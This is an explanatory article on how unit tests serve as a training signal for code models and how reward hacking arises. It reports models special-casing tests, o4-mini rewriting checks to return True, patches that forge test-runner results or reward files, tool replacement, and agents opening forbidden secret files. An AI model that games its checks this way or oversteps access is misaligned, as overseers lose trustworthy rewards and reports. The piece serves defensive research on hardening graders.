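# Test-based filtering and reward hacking in training on code

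## How unit tests become a training signal

Language models learn much of their coding skill from programs that pass automated tests. A developer gives the model a programming task, has it write many programs, and runs each one against the tests for that task. The developer can then train the model to imitate the programs that passed, or treat each pass as a reward and adjust the model to make passing programs more likely. Neither method requires anyone to read the code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a recent large model, says that coding suits reinforcement learning (training by reward) because a machine can run the candidate programs and automated tests provide feedback at scale.

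Passing the tests is evidence that a program does what the developer wants, but a wrong program can pass. A model can also learn to earn the reward without doing the task that the reward is meant to measure, which researchers call reward hacking. How often this happens depends partly on the tests and partly on how the training method uses passing results.

### One function and three tests

A unit test is a short program that runs code on a chosen input and checks the result. Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a year is a leap year:

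```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)

assert is_leap_year(2024) == True
assert is_leap_year(2023) == False
assert is_leap_year(2000) == True
```

The function at the top is the reference solution, the accepted answer to the task. (The percent sign gives the remainder of a division, so the rule picks out years divisible by 4, except century years not divisible by 400.) Each line that starts with "assert" is a unit test, which stops with an error if the function returns the wrong value. The three tests make up the task's test suite.

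The program `return year % 4 == 0` passes all three tests, although it wrongly makes 1900 a leap year. The program `return year in (2000, 2024)` also passes them, although it contains no rule about leap years. Writing code that checks for the tested inputs and returns the expected outputs is called special-casing. A fourth test on the year 1900 would catch the first program but not the second.

### Tests for a change to existing software

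Much of the current training uses larger tasks, in which the model receives a whole software project, or repository, and a request to change it. The usual format comes from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark built from 2,294 real changes to 12 Python projects. Each change had been accepted by the project, resolved a reported issue, and modified the project's test files. *SWE-bench* takes its tests from the edits to the test files and uses the remaining edits, which are the real fix, or gold patch, as the reference solution.

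Jimenez and colleagues sorted the tests by running them once before applying the gold patch and once after. A test that failed before and passed after is a fail-to-pass test, which checks the behaviour the issue asked for. A test that passed both times is a pass-to-pass test, which checks that the change has not broken something else. A task counts as solved only if every test of both kinds passes.

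The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The 51 would pass even if the code were left unchanged, so for the typical task only one test gives evidence that the issue is fixed.

The same format is now used for training. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open model on 1,000 repository tasks of this kind and 700 command-line tasks. The model gets the request but never the fail-to-pass tests, so it cannot write code to fit them directly.

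### Keeping the attempts that pass

The simpler use of tests is rejection sampling. A model makes many attempts at each task, and a test-based filter keeps every attempt whose code passes the task's tests and discards the rest. The developer then uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a model to imitate the remaining attempts. For a repository task, each training example is usually a trajectory, the full record of one attempt with its reasoning, commands, edits and final code.

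A model can learn from its own successful attempts. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the researchers ran an open model ten times on each selected task, kept the 6,548 trajectories that passed, and fine-tuned the same model on them once. Its success rate on a checked subset of SWE-bench rose from about 11% to about 20%. Badly formatted commands caused much of the initial trouble, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean the model became much better at programming.

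More often, a stronger model supplies the attempts. *Marathoner* (2026) used the large model Kimi K3 to attempt 53,000 tasks under three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and carry out its commands. The paper kept only the 40,820 attempts that passed every unit test, about a quarter of the total if each harness ran each task once, and used them in training a much smaller model.

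The filter keeps or discards each attempt based only on its final result. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that this throws away failed attempts that were partly right. They had another model mark the bad steps in failed attempts and trained on the rest, which raised the success rate by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for the plain filter. Kept attempts may also contain poor steps, a problem that gets less attention and that drawing more attempts does not fix. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) makes this point about a filter with four rounds of attempts, which gained examples only on tasks that the stronger model solved at least once.

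### Rewarding each pass

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check scores the model's own attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3. The check that decides the reward is called the verifier. For code, the verifier is usually a test suite, but it can also be a judge model or a proof checker.

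The most common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares attempts at the same task with one another. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round into four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at one task, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
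3. The algorithm turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the attempt stands above or below its group.
4. An update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt receives the same advantage. The formula therefore does not distinguish the line of code that made the tests pass, or an incorrect sentence of reasoning, from the rest of the attempt.

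If all attempts in a group pass, or all fail, each reward equals the group mean and the model learns nothing from them. This is common on hard tasks. Mehta and colleagues calculate that, with eight attempts per group, this happens 43% of the time if the model has a 10% chance of passing, and 66% of the time if the chance is 5%. They therefore gave partial credit. An attempt that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, but an attempt that fails even one pass-to-pass test earns 0, so the model cannot earn reward by breaking existing behaviour to add new behaviour. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an openly documented recipe from Amazon, kept the all-or-nothing reward. In training on repository and command-line tasks, it discarded groups whose attempts all passed or all failed and drew others to replace them.

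RLVR also differs from a single round of rejection sampling in that it repeats. The updated model makes the next attempts, so a type of program that earns a reward appears more often in the next round and can earn it again. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including what it accepts by mistake.

### The reward paid and the reward meant

The proxy reward measures whether the tests pass, while the true reward measures whether the attempt solves the task. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a small environment in which a researcher can compute both. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number exactly once and equals the target. One file holds the problem and another holds the test, and the model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success,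 and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the problem as originally set. The paper defines reward hacking as an attempt with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's model o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these were hacks. When o4-mini could not find an expression, it sometimes altered the check or made it return "True" whatever the answer. The filter could not remove these attempts because they had passed. On an ordinary coding task, the developer would not know the percentage of hacks, because nobody has a true reward that is both exact and easy to compute, and a developer who had one would train on it.

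A false positive is a wrong program that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct program that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong programs that the verifier accepts. A test can cause false negatives by calling a new function by the name it has in the gold patch, which no one could guess from the issue, so Jimenez and colleagues removed tasks with such tests. The labels also depend on what the developer wants to reward. Gupta and Joshi observe that if the true reward should reflect valid reasoning, a correct answer reached by faulty steps is also a false positive.

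### How a small error rate fills a training set

A false positive rate of 5% does not mean that 5% of the kept programs are wrong. Take 1,000 attempts, of which 100 are right, and tests that accept every right program and 5% of the wrong ones. The filter keeps the 100 right programs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so about 31% of the training set is wrong. The same tests give very different results on easier and harder tasks:

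| Attempts that are right | Right programs kept per 1,000 | Wrong programs kept per 1,000 | Wrong share of the kept programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 25 | about 5% |
| 10% | 100 | 45 | about 31% |
| 1% | 10 | about 50 | about 83% |

In general, if *p* is the share of attempts that are correct and *f* is the false positive rate, the share of the training set that is wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / (*f*(1 − *p*) + *p*). False negatives raise this share because they remove only correct programs. If the tests in the 10% case also reject a fifth of the correct programs, the wrong share rises from 31% to 36%.

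Making more attempts at the same task does not raise the share of passing programs that are correct, since it adds right and wrong ones in the same proportion. It may even make the training set as a whole worse, because the tasks that first yield a pass after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a passing program is least likely to be correct.

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also measures test quality, but by precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct. It reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection of programming problems, are wrong. Precision depends on the programs as well as the tests, so the same tests would have lower precision on a weaker model's programs. The table also assumes that the tests are equally good on easy and hard tasks, which is probably generous, since Rad and colleagues expect test coverage to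 get worse as problems get harder.

### Why a rare pass gets the largest push

GRPO also gives a passing attempt more weight on hard tasks, where few attempts pass. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight passes. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing attempt has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.33, or about 2.65, and each failure has about −0.38. If four of the eight pass, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each pass has an advantage of 1. A pass gets the most weight when it is the only one in the group.

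This makes sense if the rare pass is a correct solution. But *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) stresses that the weight depends only on how many attempts passed. A chance pass therefore gets the same weight as a correct solution would, and false positives get the most weight on hard tasks, where few attempts pass.

Hard tasks do not, however, dominate training just because their passes have large advantages. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the update from the group as a whole is largest when the attempts split evenly between passes and failures. For a group of eight, its scale is 0.5 with an even split and 0.33 with a single pass. But a false pass receives a larger share of the upward push when passes are rare. If one of four passes is false, three quarters of the push still goes to correct programs, whereas if the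 only pass is false, all of it goes to an incorrect program.

The extreme case is a task that the model cannot solve. With a perfect verifier, every program would fail, so the task would give no training signal and do no harm. If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs, about a third of the groups of eight will contain at least one pass, and every rewarded program will be wrong. Discarding groups whose programs all receive the same reward does not remove these groups, because they usually contain both passes and failures.

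Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation. Chang and colleagues did so when training their model to search the web, where a judge model graded the answers and was not always consistent. They calculate that in groups of 16, the division gives a lone success about 3.9 times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group, which amplifies grading errors until they have as much effect as real solutions. Their run without the division scored higher at every matched evaluation. In a group of eight, omitting the division would cut the ratio from 2.65 to 1.75, so a lone pass would still get the larger push.

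### What a pass leaves open

A program that passes its tests may still behave differently from the reference solution on inputs the tests don't cover. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue concerned an unexpected error about imaginary coordinates. One coding agent's patch passed the benchmark's tests, but it didn't raise an error on another input with a complex coordinate, where the reference solution correctly did.

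A pass also doesn't show where the solution came from. The model may have worked it out, remembered it from earlier training, or found it during the attempt. The repository copies that Jimenez and colleagues made for SWE-bench preserve each project's full history of changes, including the accepted fix. If a model copies the fix from that history, the tests will pass just as they would if it had worked out the fix itself. This is one form of solution leakage, in which all or part of the reference solution reaches the model while it works or while someone writes its training data.

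The tests also check only the code, not the reasoning that comes before it, yet SFT trains the model to imitate that reasoning and GRPO rewards it along with the program. Suppose a developer gives the reference solution for the leap-year task to the model that writes the training examples. That model can copy the rule about 400 and then write reasoning that seems to arrive at it, which is known as rationalisation. The example passes all three tests, but a model trained on it will later have to find such rules without being given a solution.

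## Wrong programs that pass incomplete tests

A test suite checks a program's behavior only on the inputs it covers. In the leap-year task, a function must answer yes or no for each of the 400 years from 1800 to 2199, and the three tests check three of those answers. Each of the other 397 answers can be right or wrong, so 2^397 different functions pass, and only one of them is correct. Testing one more year halves that number, but ruling out every wrong function requires testing all 400 years. Most software has far too many possible inputs to test them all.

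Nobody would write most of those functions, so the count does not show how often a wrong program passes in practice. Long and Rinard (2016) provided an early measurement in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, which studied two automated program repair tools. The tools tried many small edits to a buggy program and ran the tests on each result. Across 69 real bugs in eight open-source projects, there were typically hundreds to a thousand wrong patches that passed for every correct one. For PHP, which had about ten times as many tests as any other project in the study, there were only tens.

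A patch can pass an incomplete test suite by deleting the code that caused a failure, as long as no test checks what else that code did. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) recounts a finding that most of the passing patches from three early repair tools amounted to deleting functionality. Language models write far better patches than those tools did, so that proportion doesn't apply to them, but their mistakes can still pass because of the same gaps in the tests.

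A test can also run the right input but check too little of the result. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to write a program whose compressed output was smaller than a baseline. The model's program cut a valid gzip file to one byte less than the baseline's length. The result was no longer a valid gzip file, but the tests compared only the lengths.

### Code fitted to the tests

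Special-casing exploits these gaps most directly. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found examples in data that developers had already used to train a model. In one task, a test checked a particular path into some nested data, and the passing patch contained this line:

```python
if "root[4]['b'][2]" in path: continue
```

The line handles only that exact path. Another patch checked for the seeds used in the tests (starting values that make random numbers repeatable) and returned answers from a table the model had written.

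Rajan also asked models to write passing but wrong patches on purpose. One target was the benchmark from *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), whose maintainers had experts audit every task. One passing patch for this benchmark was supposed to rewrite database-style queries by a general rule, but consisted of a 16-entry table of the tested queries. Another added a security option for untrusted arguments, but the option rejected only the two arguments in the tests. On older SWE-bench tasks, patches hard-coded the name of the test's database or the exact text that a test expected. One patch applied the fix only when it detected that certain test functions were running.

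Like `return year in (2000, 2024)`, the query table hard-codes answers for the tested inputs. If the model can see the tests, it can handle a seventeenth tested query just by adding a seventeenth entry. Hiding the tests makes this harder, but a model can still special-case an example from the issue, and the patch will pass if the tests reuse that example.

### Partial fixes, new faults and unrelated tests

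Many wrong programs pass without appearing to have been written to fit the tests. Rajan found nine wrong patches in a sample from NVIDIA's training set Open-SWE-Traces, and seven were partial fixes or broke something else. One of them was for a function that should draw a random sample, but on the issue's own example the function still returned the first items in their original order. In another training set, a patch to a registry of lexers (programs that split source code into tokens) loaded only 400 of the 589 lexers. A patch for the astronomy library Astropy handled the version number "1.14dev", which the issue mentioned, but still crashed on "1.14rc1".

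The SymPy patch described earlier is a different kind of mistake, a regression. It removed the unwanted error about imaginary coordinates but also removed an error that users needed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* identifies one reason regressions get through: SWE-bench runs only the test files that the accepted fix changed. When the study ran each project's other tests on 877 passing patches from three coding agents, 7.8% of the patches failed. One Django patch, for instance, wrote session data in a form that an existing decoding function apparently could not read. The test that revealed this was in a file the benchmark had not run.

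Sometimes the tests have nothing to do with the issue. The other two wrong patches from Open-SWE-Traces came from tasks where the original developers had submitted a fix along with unrelated work, and the tests checked only the unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the issue could earn the full reward. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) explains that developers originally wrote issues and code changes for human collaboration, so the description, code and tests do not always match. This mismatch can also cause false negatives.

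### Running a patch beside the reference solution

A developer who already has a reference solution can look for these errors by differential testing, which means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* introduced a tool for this called PatchDiff. It asks a language model for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. Rajan adapted the idea to training data, where the tests had already decided which examples to keep:

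1. Rajan extracts the patch from a kept trajectory and sets it aside if its changed lines match the reference solution.
2. A model reads the issue, the reference solution and the patch, then writes a probe, a script that calls the changed code on about 6 to 12 inputs. It marks each input as one that the issue describes or one that it does not.
3. The probe runs twice with the reference solution and once with the patch. Rajan drops any input on which the two reference runs disagree, since those results vary by chance.
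4. If the patch and the reference still disagree on an input that the issue describes, a model reviews the case. It sees the issue, both patches and the results, and calls the difference wrong, harmless or unclear.

The final review can only clear patches, not mark them as wrong, so every patch counted as wrong has at least one input on which its output visibly differs from the reference's. The method can miss errors, because a patch that matches the reference on a dozen inputs may still differ on others.

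### Wrong patches in released training data

Rajan mainly studied SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model that its developers fine-tuned on 5,016 passing trajectories. The tasks came from SWE-smith, which makes them by inserting bugs into working Python projects, so the reference solution reverses the bug. Rajan extracted 3,973 patches, of which 280 matched the reference. Rajan then took one patch per task in 12 projects from the rest and obtained a result for 873.

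Of those 873 patches, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference solution on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. The reviewing model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, judged 60 of these 169 patches wrong (6.9% of all 873). It called 91 harmless, for reasons such as a different order or format, and 18 unclear. A second model, which did not see these verdicts, agreed on 56 of the 60 and called another 32 wrong. So 6.4% of the 873 patches count as wrong if both models must agree, and 10.5% if one is enough.

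All the reviewers were models, and no person labelled any of these cases. A third reviewer agreed with the first on 90% of 40 randomly chosen cases, but it was a fresh copy of the same model, and the model that wrote the probes belongs to the same family. The reviewers could therefore all misjudge what an issue requires and still agree.

Rajan ran similar audits on two other sets. One of them, R2E-Gym, takes its tasks from real changes to software projects, and another open coding model was trained on its trajectories.

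| Training set | Patches with a result | Wrong, according to the model review | Differed only on inputs outside the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent-LM-32B's data | 873 | 6.9% | 41% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% | 59% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% | 43% |

Rajan used a stricter rule for Open-SWE-Traces, counting a patch as wrong only if two models labeled it wrong and a further review confirmed it. The lower figure therefore does not show that that dataset is cleaner. If every patch that only one of the two models labeled wrong were also wrong, the rate would be 4.4%.

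The percentages for the first two sets also exclude patches that match the reference line for line. Counting them would lower the 6.9% to about 6.4% if the 12 projects are typical of the whole set, but they may not be, because Rajan did not choose them at random.

An error in the opposite direction is probably larger. The reviewers looked only at differences on inputs that the issue describes, and the last column of the table shows how many patches they never examined. A regression usually breaks something that the issue does not mention. In the PatchDiff study, researchers judged 22 of the patches they inspected to be wrong, and 11 of those were regressions. Rajan treats the 19.4% as an upper bound on wrong fixes, but it can bound only the errors on inputs that the issue describes.

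Rajan later extended the audit to the remaining SWE-smith trajectories and found 264 more wrong fixes, bringing the total to 324. He obtained tests that catch 290 of the 324. In 92 of the 264 new cases, the agent had stopped before submitting its patch. *From Patches to Trajectories* similarly reports that in another training set, 7.6% to 9.3% of the kept trajectories, depending on the model that produced them, ran out of steps before finishing normally and passed by accident.

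All these percentages are shares of the kept programs, not false positive rates.

### How many tasks accept a wrong patch

The wrong patches in the training data came from agents that were trying to solve the tasks. Rajan had models deliberately look for wrong patches that would pass the tests, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that professional developers had screened. The attacking model received the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, then proposed up to three patches meant to pass without solving the issue. Rajan calls a task hackable if at least one passing patch behaves differently from the reference solution on a probe input.

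The first attacker, Claude Sonnet 4, passed 14 tasks, but on three of them every passing patch repeated the reference solution, which left 11 hackable tasks. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked the same tasks three times with the reference solution in view and three times without it. The table gives Sonnet 5.5's averages.

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable through an input that the issue describes |
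|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The attacker is worse at writing wrong patches when it can't see the reference solution, because it often writes the real fix by mistake. Without the reference, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the reference solution, compared with 6 of 141 when it could see it. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes is often the fix itself. The model may also have remembered some of the fixes from its training, since SWE-bench Verified is public.

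The tests were identical in all three rows, so the rate depends on more than the tests. In principle, nearly every task accepts some wrong patch, since special-casing can satisfy almost any fixed set of tests. A measured rate is the share of tasks that a particular attacker managed to exploit with the information and attempts it had. More attempts uncover more exploitable tasks. Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28 or 29 tasks in each run when it could see the reference, but 35 different tasks over the three runs. Rajan recommends that anyone reporting such a rate name the attacker and repeat the runs.

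The 32.0% figure is the most relevant of the three to training, because a model in training should not see the reference solution. This attacker could read the fail-to-pass tests and was instructed to cheat, while a model in training may have neither the tests nor such instructions. But reinforcement learning gives a model many more attempts and rewards any program that passes, so the model may learn to write wrong programs that pass tests it could not cheat at the start.

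Some of these gaps remain even after experts repair the tasks. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 had repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 still found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Another 35 of the sampled tasks had a passing patch that the probes could not show to be right or wrong.

Rajan also checked whether ordinary coding agents do better on hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, agents passed the 28 hackable tasks from one Sonnet 5.5 run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. A simpler explanation for most of that difference is that the attacker can exploit only tasks it can pass, and tasks that one capable model can pass are easier for other models too. When Rajan compared hackable tasks only with others the attacker had passed, a modest difference remained in the pooled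 results, so the correlation is weak evidence that agents gain much from the gaps in these tests.

### When a different answer is also right

All of these measurements start from a difference between a patch and the reference solution, which is only one way to solve the task. In the position paper *Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering*, Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that grading against a single reference penalises equally valid alternatives. They want benchmarks to specify which behaviours a task requires and which are incidental to the reference.

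The objection is correct that a difference from the reference is not always an error. If every difference counted as an error, Rajan's audit would have called 60.7% of the patches wrong instead of 6.9%. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. R2E-Gym had more differences outside the issue than SWE-smith. This is expected, because R2E-Gym's references are real project changes that could be written in many valid ways, while SWE-smith's only reverse small inserted bugs.

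Careful manual review also finds many valid alternatives to the reference fix. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 passing patches from one coding agent. They judged 12.75% incorrect and 14.74% incomplete, and another 3.59% changed the wrong files. Correct fixes that differed from the reference made up 30.27%, about the same share as those three groups combined.

Reading a patch does not always show whether it is correct, however. PatchDiff found a difference in 29.6% of the 877 passing patches, and the researchers inspected 77 of these by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, mostly because the issue lacked detail. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong, based on the 22 clear cases and the assumption that the sample is typical.

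People also disagree about whether a patch is correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which five professional developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. In another study it covers, automatic tests found differences from the reference in 16 patches that researchers had labelled correct. When these were rechecked, ten of the labels turned out to be wrong and six of the differences were false alarms. A difference from the reference is therefore a good reason to recheck a patch, even one that an expert has approved.

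Yao and colleagues try to answer the objection by taking the requirements from the task description instead of the reference. A model writes a test for something the description requires, and the test counts only if the reference passes it. A second model then rejects tests that check for anything the description does not require. If a requirement is only implied and most of the models miss it, the audit attributes the failure to the description and does not count the patch as wrong.

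By this standard, 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks were wrong. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified but 43.5% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long tasks written from scratch. The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSWE. Rajan audited passing DeepSWE patches too and confirmed only 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) as wrong.

Most of the gap between the two audits probably comes from how Rajan reviewed the patches, and little of it from the differences in models and benchmark versions. In Rajan's audit, 542 of the 1,344 patches (about 40%) gave a different answer from the reference on something the instructions required, which is close to Yao and colleagues' 43.5%. But Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if two models called it wrong and a third, stricter review confirmed it. This process cleared nearly all the differences or left them undecided. The 0.9% is therefore a minimum, while the 43.5%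 includes any departure from the instructions that a test can demonstrate, however small.

*Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether maintainers, the people who run software projects, would accept code written by AI. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's report on the study. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the inconsistency of such decisions. Maintainers also reject working code for its quality or style, so this figure is not an error rate and is not direct evidence about the 6.9%.

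## Programs that interfere with the test run

Even a thorough test suite can pass incorrect code if the model can interfere with the test run. The model works in a container, a closed-off copy of an operating system that holds the project's files, and in many setups the tests later run in the same container. The model can then edit or delete a test, replace a program that the tests rely on, alter the data they read, or forge the result. o4-mini used the simplest of these methods when it rewrote the check in the Countdown-Code environment.

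### From the finished attempt to the reward

In a test run for a repository task, a grading script copies the official test files into the project, starts the test runner (the program that finds and runs the tests), reads the runner's output to see which tests passed, and writes the reward.

Copying in the official test files undoes any edits the model made to them but does not affect other files. SWE-bench restores the test files that the accepted fix changed and leaves new files in place. A model can therefore add a settings file that the test runner loads automatically, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. They wrote a nine-line file that makes the runner report every test as passed, so nearly all SWE-bench tasks count as solved.

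A fresh container alone does not stop this attack, because the patch can include the settings file. The grader also has to restrict which changes it copies over. In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe doing this when training coding agents at Alibaba. They export only a cleaned source-code patch, apply it in a fresh sandbox, and add held-out tests, which the model never sees, late in the process. The model's other edits in its own container therefore do not affect the reward. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolates and restores protected test files for the same reason.

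The test runner depends on other software, such as libraries and system tools, and in a shared container the model can replace any of it. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The test ran a system tool and read the resolutions from its output. Instead of setting up the display, one model replaced the tool with a script that printed the expected text. A process that the model leaves running can also change files during the tests, so the coding benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) stops such processes before grading. Applying the patch in a fresh sandbox and running the tests there solves both problems, because the patch includes neither replaced system tools nor running processes.

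Python tests usually load the submitted program into the same process as the test runner, where it can change functions that the tests use. KernelBench, for example, scores programs for graphics chips by how much faster they run than a reference program. According to Zhong and colleagues, its test read the time through an ordinary Python function, which the submitted program could change so that no time seemed to pass. Another submission found the reference program in memory and gave it extra work, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. To prevent this, the grader has to run the submitted program in a separate process that cannot access the clock or the reference program.

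The test runner reports its results as text and an exit code, a number that signals success or failure. A program can produce both without running any tests. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) avoids this by running each hidden test case in its own process, which returns only the program's answer. The program cannot read the expected answer, and anything it prints besides its own answer does not count as a result.

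The last step of a test run is to write the reward. FrontierSWE, a benchmark of 17 software tasks, read its scores from a file in the sandbox where the model had worked. Wang and colleagues showed that a model could write a winning score to that file in advance, and that the score would stand if the grading script stopped early. *sudo L7* instead takes the grade from the grader's output and records signs of tampering, such as a reward file that existed before grading.

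### Attacking a grader before using it

Ghosh built three tasks in which a process outside the model's reach signs a record of every command, network request and opening of a forbidden file. A verifier with no network connection then computes the reward from the signed record, which also includes the final state of the work. Anyone with the record can recompute the reward.

In one task, the model writes code that sorts version numbers, then reports whether its last test run passed. A correct program passes 16 of the 17 visible tests and fails the other because that test's data contradict the project's written rules, so the honest report is "failed". To report a pass, the model has to change the test, add a special case for it, fake the run or misstate the result.

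Before releasing a task, Ghosh runs honest solutions, which must score 1, and scripted cheats, which must score 0. The release has 4 honest solutions and 40 cheats. Trial runs and a hostile review still found holes that the first cheats had missed:

- A file in the project could take the place of the test runner and print a passing summary.
- The submitted code could search the disk for the hidden test cases while the grader was running it.
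- The grader did not catch a program that special-cased the whole list of versions in the contradictory test.
- In a task about replacing a leaked key, a cheat that wrote the new secret backwards into a script scored 1.

The checks also gave some honest work a score of 0. Ghosh fixed these cases and kept each one as a test, but does not say how many there were. The method is probably worse at finding this kind of error, because each task has about 20 cheats but only two honest solutions. A correct attempt that works differently from both could still fail.

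After these repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 made 127 attempts at eight tasks and never took a shortcut that a grader rewarded. Only one of the eight tasks is public, and Ghosh did not train a model against the graders, which might have uncovered holes that ordinary attempts miss. A correct program can still earn an undeserved pass by special-casing a pair of versions that the hidden cases do not cover and then truthfully reporting that the tests passed.

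The signed record also showed rule-breaking that a check of the final state would miss. In the key-replacement task, three Claude models opened a forbidden file of secrets in 11 of 24 attempts, typically while searching the whole project for copies of the old key. Some filtered the file out of the search results, but the search had already opened it. Ghosh then repeated the rule in the instructions and added that such searches break it. In 24 further attempts, no model opened the file.

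### How common such flaws are

Wang and colleagues audited ten popular benchmarks with BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code and look for eight classes of flaw. The agent then writes an attack that uses only what a model could see and do in a normal run. It found 219 flaws, and on nine of the ten benchmarks its attacks scored close to 100% without solving any tasks.

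The total of 219 flaws is not very informative by itself, because it includes minor flaws and many that affect only one task. A few basic design choices caused most of the harm. On six of the ten benchmarks, the main flaw was that the model and the grader shared an environment, or that the grader accepted output the model could have written. Either flaw can make every task in a benchmark exploitable.

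This interference is also hard to patch. Patches stopped almost all the original attacks, but a second audit found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four had better isolation from the start, and after three rounds of attack and repair, less than 10% of the tasks on each were hackable. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that run the model's code and the grader in one process need a different design.

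BenchJack's agent could read the grading code, but Zhong and colleagues gave three models only the task descriptions and told them to pass each task without solving it. Of 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks, 323 (16%) were hackable. A judge model separated the hacks from real solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms when they checked the first 49 hackable tasks by hand.

Two related papers report different numbers of hackable tasks from the same 3,632 successful attacks. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which released the attacks as a dataset, counts 331 out of 1,860. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) counts 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. A higher total of 1,968 tasks counts 108 tasks twice because they appear in more than one benchmark. The rise from 323 to 409 hackable tasks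 comes entirely from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count went from 85 to 171.

Most of these attacks did not interfere with the test run. Bercovich and colleagues sorted them into overlapping categories, and 2,243 (62%) were programs that passed without doing the real work. Another 428 replaced a program or library, 322 tampered with shared data or settings, and 236 manipulated a timer, counter or score. These last three groups make up at most 27% of the attacks, so the audit is better evidence of weak tests than of tampering.

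The attackers in both audits were told to cheat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) instead examines how coding agents behaved in an environment that its developers had already hardened. Attempts in which agents tampered with the tests passed about 47% of the time, and those in which they tampered with the surrounding grading software about 41%, compared with 60% overall. Tampering therefore does not seem to have helped agents pass, although they may tamper mainly when they are already failing. Some developers also look for tampering afterwards. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes searching trajectories for modified evaluation scripts and excluding confirmed hacks from training.

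### Automatic attack and repair

Zhong and colleagues also automated the repairs with a loop of three models. The hacker looks for a way to pass without solving the task, and the fixer changes the grading code to block it. The solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver passes. In the next round, the hacker attacks the new grading code.

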